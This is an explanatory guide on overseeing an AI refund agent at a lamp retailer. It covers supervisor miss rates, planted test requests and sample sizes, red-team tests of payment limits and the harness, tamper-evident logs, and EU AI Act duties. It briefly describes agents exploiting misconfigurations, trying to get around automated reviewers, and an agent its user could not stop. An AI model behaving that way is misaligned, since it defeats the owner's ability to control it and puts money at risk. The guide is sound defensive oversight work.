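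At a median of 33.2 seconds each, 800 reviews of the full request take about 7.4 hours a month, which costs about £111 at the £15 an hour used earlier. With the conventional prompt, each review takes 16.3 seconds, for a total of 3.6 hours a month. With the service's conditions in place, the full request therefore costs an extra £56 a month and stops about 2.5 more wrong refunds, which saves £246 if they average £100.

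The full request also leads supervisors to refuse more correct refunds. The volunteers refused 8.3% of legitimate actions with the conventional prompt and 14.2% with the full request. At those rates, supervisors would mistakenly refuse about 65 and 110 of the 780 correct refunds each month. After paying for the extra reviewing time, the shop benefits from the full request only if each additional mistaken refusal costs less than about £4. This limit is stricter than the £9.50 worked out earlier, mainly because these refunds are half the size. Four pounds pays for about 16 minutes of a supervisor's time, which is plenty to correct a mistake, but it is far less than the cost of losing a customer.

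### If real approvers do worse

Half of the requests in the study were bad, but only one in 40 is bad at the shop. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same tendency.

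*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes among seven students missed slightly more, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most voters make. A shop that adds supervisors should therefore let any one of them stop a refund.

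Refund requests are easier to judge than X-rays or blood cells because a good request identifies the problem. A four-fold increase is therefore a pessimistic assumption. The table below shows the results at several unsafe approval rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Unsafe approval rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong refunds paid without the conditions | With the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
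| 24.2% | Hossain and colleagues, full request | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 40.3% | Yan, approval of every action | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| 55.0% | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| 86.4% | Anthropic's paid testers, planted dangerous commands | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| 96.8% | Four times the 24.2% | 19.4 | 7.7 |

The other assumptions matter less than the supervisors' rate. If none of the 20 wrong refunds broke a condition, the result with the full request would rise from 1.9 to 4.8, whereas changing the supervisors' rate alone can raise it to 7.7. The number of wrong refunds could be far from 20, but the shop can estimate it by checking old refunds against its returns log. It has no similar record of how attentive its supervisors are.

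The conditions help most when supervisors make more mistakes. They prevent about three wrong payments a month at the lowest error rate in the table and nearly 12 at the highest. With the conditions in place, even a supervisor who approved everything could let through only eight wrong refunds of up to £200 each.

The shop can reduce that number by turning some of the supervisor's work into a rule. Suppose four of the eight remaining wrong refunds are for lamps that never came back. The shop connects its returns log to the payment service and adds a seventh condition, that the warehouse has recorded the return. The wrong refunds paid then fall from 1.9 to 1.0 at the lowest rate and from 7.7 to 3.9 at the highest. The condition would also block refunds for lamps that arrived broken and that the shop doesn't want back. Staff need a way to exempt those orders, and the agent must not be able to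 use it.

In the blood-cell experiment, people raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare. Supervisors will probably refuse fewer than 110 correct refunds a month if only one in 40 of those they review is wrong, but they will also miss more of the wrong ones.

### The refunds that nobody reviews

Wrong refunds among the 9,200 small ones could cost the shop more than those among the 800 large ones. If the same 2.5% are wrong, the agent makes 230 wrong small refund requests a month. If the service's original six conditions stop the same 60% of these, 92 get through, at a cost of £1,840. The wrong large refunds that get past a supervisor who sees the full request cost about £190.

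Reviewing the small refunds as well would hardly be worth the cost. It would take about 85 hours a month and cost £1,273. If supervisors missed 24.2% of the 92 small refunds that should be refused, they would stop about 70 and save £1,395. The remaining £122 would have to cover the cost of roughly 1,270 mistaken refusals.

The seventh condition does much better. If half of the 92 wrong small refunds are also for goods that never came back, it saves £920 a month, and the only reviewing time it needs is for marking the exempt orders.

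## Testing the approval step and the service's limits

The retailer estimated its wrong refunds using approval rates from other people's experiments. To find its own supervisors' rate, it has to test them in dozens of trials, because someone who catches one bad request may miss the next. A limit in code always gives the same result for the same input, so one attempt per rule and per route is usually enough.

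### Planting requests that supervisors should refuse

The shop mixes a few bad requests into the ordinary queue and counts how many the supervisors approve. These planted requests must be harmless, so the harness displays them like any others but saves no call to run. If a supervisor clicks "Refund", no refund is issued.

The best errors to plant are ones that only a person can catch, such as a refund for the wrong one of two identical lamps. A £480 refund on a £48 order wouldn't test the supervisor, because the payment service blocks it anyway. To test their monitoring program, Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 harmful workflows, each with a harmless twin, and kept 24 of the pairs out of development. The shop can do both. If each planted error has a harmless twin that differs in one fact, a supervisor can't score well by refusing every request for an expensive lamp. Holding some cases back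 keeps the designer from tuning the approval screen to the test.

It is harder to keep the planted requests realistically rare. The retailer's queue already has about 20 wrong requests among 800 each month. Planting 20 more a month makes wrong requests twice as common, about one in 20, and supervisors who see them more often will probably catch a larger share. Planting ten a month makes them one in 27, but the test takes twice as long.

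Half of the planted requests should come early in a shift and half late, since Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. If the retailer has two supervisors, each answers about 19 requests a day, so neither reaches 50. But a supervisor who saves a week's requests for Friday afternoon answers about 95 in one sitting, and the retailer should test that case too.

Supervisors should know that the shop plants test requests, but not when. Knowing this will probably make them more careful, so the measured rate will look somewhat better than their usual performance. If the shop punishes supervisors for mistakes, they may start refusing any doubtful request.

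A supervisor who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair that rate with the legitimate approval rate, the share of proper requests that the approver allows. The gap between the two rates measures how well the approver tells good requests from bad. Someone who refuses one request in ten at random scores 90% on both, so the gap is zero. In the interface study, the gap was 36.7 points with a bare description and 61.6 with the consequence-first screen. Measuring the legitimate rate in the ordinary queue takes little extra work, because a colleague only has to recheck the refusals.

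For a few requests, the shop can also ask supervisors how sure they are. Hossain and colleagues scored their volunteers' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated chance of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Volunteers who saw the bare description did not do much better than that, scoring 0.210, while those who saw the consequence-first screen scored 0.143.

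### How many requests to plant

Suppose the owner can accept an unsafe approval rate of 10% but not one of 30%. If a supervisor approves each planted request with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of approving at most *c* out of *n* is

*P* = Σ (from *k* = 0 to *c*) C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. The owner picks *n* and the pass mark *c* so that a 10% supervisor usually passes and a 30% supervisor usually fails.

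| Planted requests | Pass mark (most approvals allowed) | Chance that a 10% supervisor fails | Chance that a 30% supervisor passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 15% |
| 25 | 4 | 10% | 9% |
| 41 | 7 | 5% | 5% |

For example, with ten plants, a supervisor who has a 30% chance of approving each one approves none with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and exactly one with probability 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or 12.1%, so that supervisor passes 14.9% of the time.

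Ten planted requests are too few for an important decision, and 25 are a sensible minimum. The shop should plant 25 for each supervisor and judge the two separately, because a combined average can hide a careless supervisor. At 20 planted requests a month between them, that takes two and a half months.

Comparing two versions of the request screen takes more. To tell 10% from 30% with the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each version needs about

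(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59 plants.

The same formula gives about 460 per version to detect the gap between the full log (32.5%) and the consequence-first screen (24.2%). Hossain and colleagues had 120, too few to settle it. A small shop can't run a comparison that large, so it is better off adopting the screen that published evidence favours and checking that its own supervisors pass.

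### Trying to get past the limits

A vendor's description of its limits is weak evidence that they work. None of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct. Two have formal analyses of their design, but nobody has verified the programs themselves. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US standards agency wrote with two security agencies, advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. It recommends having people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but using AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm a critical system.

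In most of the tests below, the tester bypasses the harness and uses the agent's credential to send requests to the payment service from a command line. The orders are the tester's own purchases on the tester's own cards, so if one of the retailer's limits fails, the money only goes back to the tester.

| What the tester does | Result that counts as a pass |
| --- | --- |
| Refunds £20 on a valid order | The service pays |
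| Refunds £200.01 on a £250 order | The service refuses |
| Refunds more than the order cost | The service refuses |
| Asks for the money on a different card | The service refuses |
| Sends a partial refund twice with one reference number | The service pays once |
| Sends two £150 refunds at the same instant, with £200 of the daily cap left | The service pays one |
| Tries to delete an order, change a price and create a key | The service refuses all three |
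| Withdraws the credential, then uses it | The service refuses |
| Deletes the "ask first" instruction and sends a £120 refund through the harness | The harness holds it |
| Approves £60, then changes the saved call to £160 | The checking program refuses |
| Sends an approved call a second time | The checking program refuses |
| Refunds the order by hand after the approval | The harness asks again |

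The list includes the £20 refund, which should succeed, because every request fails with a credential that has stopped working, and such a credential would pass most of the other tests. After each attempt, the tester should look up the order in the payment company's own records, since an error message doesn't prove that no money moved. The tester should also try the forbidden operations through every route the service offers, because Railway's delay on deletions used to apply to its dashboard but not its API.

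The missing-instruction test can be misleading because the agent may ask for approval out of general caution even without the instruction, and that run doesn't test the harness. The tester should write the £120 tool call by hand and send it to the harness as if the model had produced it.

To test the backups, the tester copies the whole order database to a spare volume, deletes that volume, and recovers it during the undo window. Then the tester deletes it again, lets the window close, and restores from the backup. Each time, somebody records how long the recovery took, how old the newest order is, and whether the number of orders and their total value match the original. The owner should set the pass mark beforehand, for example recovery within four hours and at most one day's orders lost. Finally, the tester uses the agent's credential to try to delete the backup and shorten the undo window,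 and both attempts must fail.

The shop should also time how long it takes to stop the agent, because Summer Yue could not stop hers from her phone. A supervisor away from the office tries to halt a long, harmless job, and the tester measures how long the service keeps accepting the agent's requests. The delay may be longer than expected, because some tokens work until they expire. NIST recommends regular drills that cover detection, response and recovery.

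The tests are worth repeating whenever the model, the harness or a permission changes, because fixing one weakness can introduce another. When Anthropic strengthened its automated reviewer against Apollo Research's attacks, the new version caught about half of the held-back attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

### What the log must hold

Someone who has only the log should be able to reconstruct any decision, including a refusal.

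| Question | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| What did the approver see? | The exact text and buttons on the screen, the time they appeared, and the rule that triggered the request |
| Who decided? | The approver's identity from the login, the time of the answer, the choice, and any reason given |
| What ran? | The full call, its keyed code, the user, the agent, the session and the name of the credential |
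| What did the service answer? | The result or refusal, the service's own reference number, and its time |

The harness has to save the approval screen when it appears. Royce Priem, commenting on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU discussion site, argues that documents written later cannot recover what the person saw or whether they could still have intervened. The request can't be reliably rebuilt from the order record later, because the record may have changed.

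The log also has to distinguish the agent from the user. Otherwise, OpenID Foundation (2026) warns, investigators can't determine which of them was responsible. In October, NIST staff and a colleague from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one of them calls for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. One way to build such a record is to store the log under an account the agent can't use and include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone later edits an entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

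A colleague who wasn't involved tests the log by picking ten refunds and answering the table's four questions from the log alone. Each month the shop should also match every refund in the payment company's records to an approval, to the rule for refunds of £50 or less, or to a refund that staff issued by hand. A refund that matches none of these bypassed the harness.

### Warning signs between tests

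Whether a very high approval rate is a warning sign depends on how many requests are estimated to be wrong. If 20 of the retailer's 800 requests are wrong, a supervisor who makes no mistakes approves 780, or 97.5%. A higher rate in any month means that some wrong refunds got through, and a rate of 100% means that all 20 did.

A supervisor who decides in a second or two can't have read the full request. The shop should count these fast decisions for each supervisor and each hour of the day, because a single request left open over lunch can raise the average decision time enough to hide them.

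"Always allow" rules tend to pile up. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Somebody at the shop should print the rules each month and delete any that nobody can explain.

A credential left active after its task ends can still be used. The owner should list every credential with its purpose, creation date and last use, and revoke those whose task is over. If a credential has been used since its task ended, the owner should find out why the same day.

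Tracking how often actions are blocked is also useful. At Gusto, the payroll company, the automated reviewer has refused at least one action in about 10% of coding sessions since mid-May. A company that knows its usual rate will notice if it doubles, which may mean an agent is trying to get around the check, or drops to zero, which may mean somebody has switched the check off.

### What EU law requires

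The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The lamp shop's refund agent probably falls outside that category, but the Act's list of duties is still useful for checking a design.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias).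 For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require approval before each action, and it sets no maximum unsafe approval rate. An approval step can let a person override the agent, but an approver who sees only "Share the report" can hardly interpret the output correctly. The clause on over-reliance is the weakest, because a supervisor can be aware of automation bias and still approve the wrong refund. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines why the clause is hard to enforce. Results from planted requests would be better evidence than a training certificate, since they record what supervisors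 did.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk as defined in the Act, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties now start later than the Act first provided. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects this year's amendments, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

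### Is there an official test?

As of early December 2026, no regulator or standards body appears to have published a test of whether people catch an AI agent's bad requests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) pointed to European and international standards then in development. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft. It contains requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, and its public comment period ended on 7 October, according to the German standards institute DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). NIST plans a practice guide on agent identity with worked examples, but says current standards and technology don't yet fully meet its ten principles.

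For agents specifically, the closest document is *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard. It consists of checks that begin "Verify that", including one for hard limits on an agent's spending. It also calls for explicit checkpoints before privileged or irreversible outcomes. However, a checkpoint can exist and still let through 55% of bad requests.

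The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to describing a test of the people who review decisions. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, covers human checks on AI decisions in general. It suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check whether their input is meaningful. It also expects organisations to write a test plan that sets the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, to keep reviewers' caseloads manageable, and to report the results to senior management. It leaves the numbers to the organisation. The retailer could use 25 planted requests for each supervisor, a target of 10% and a pass mark of four.
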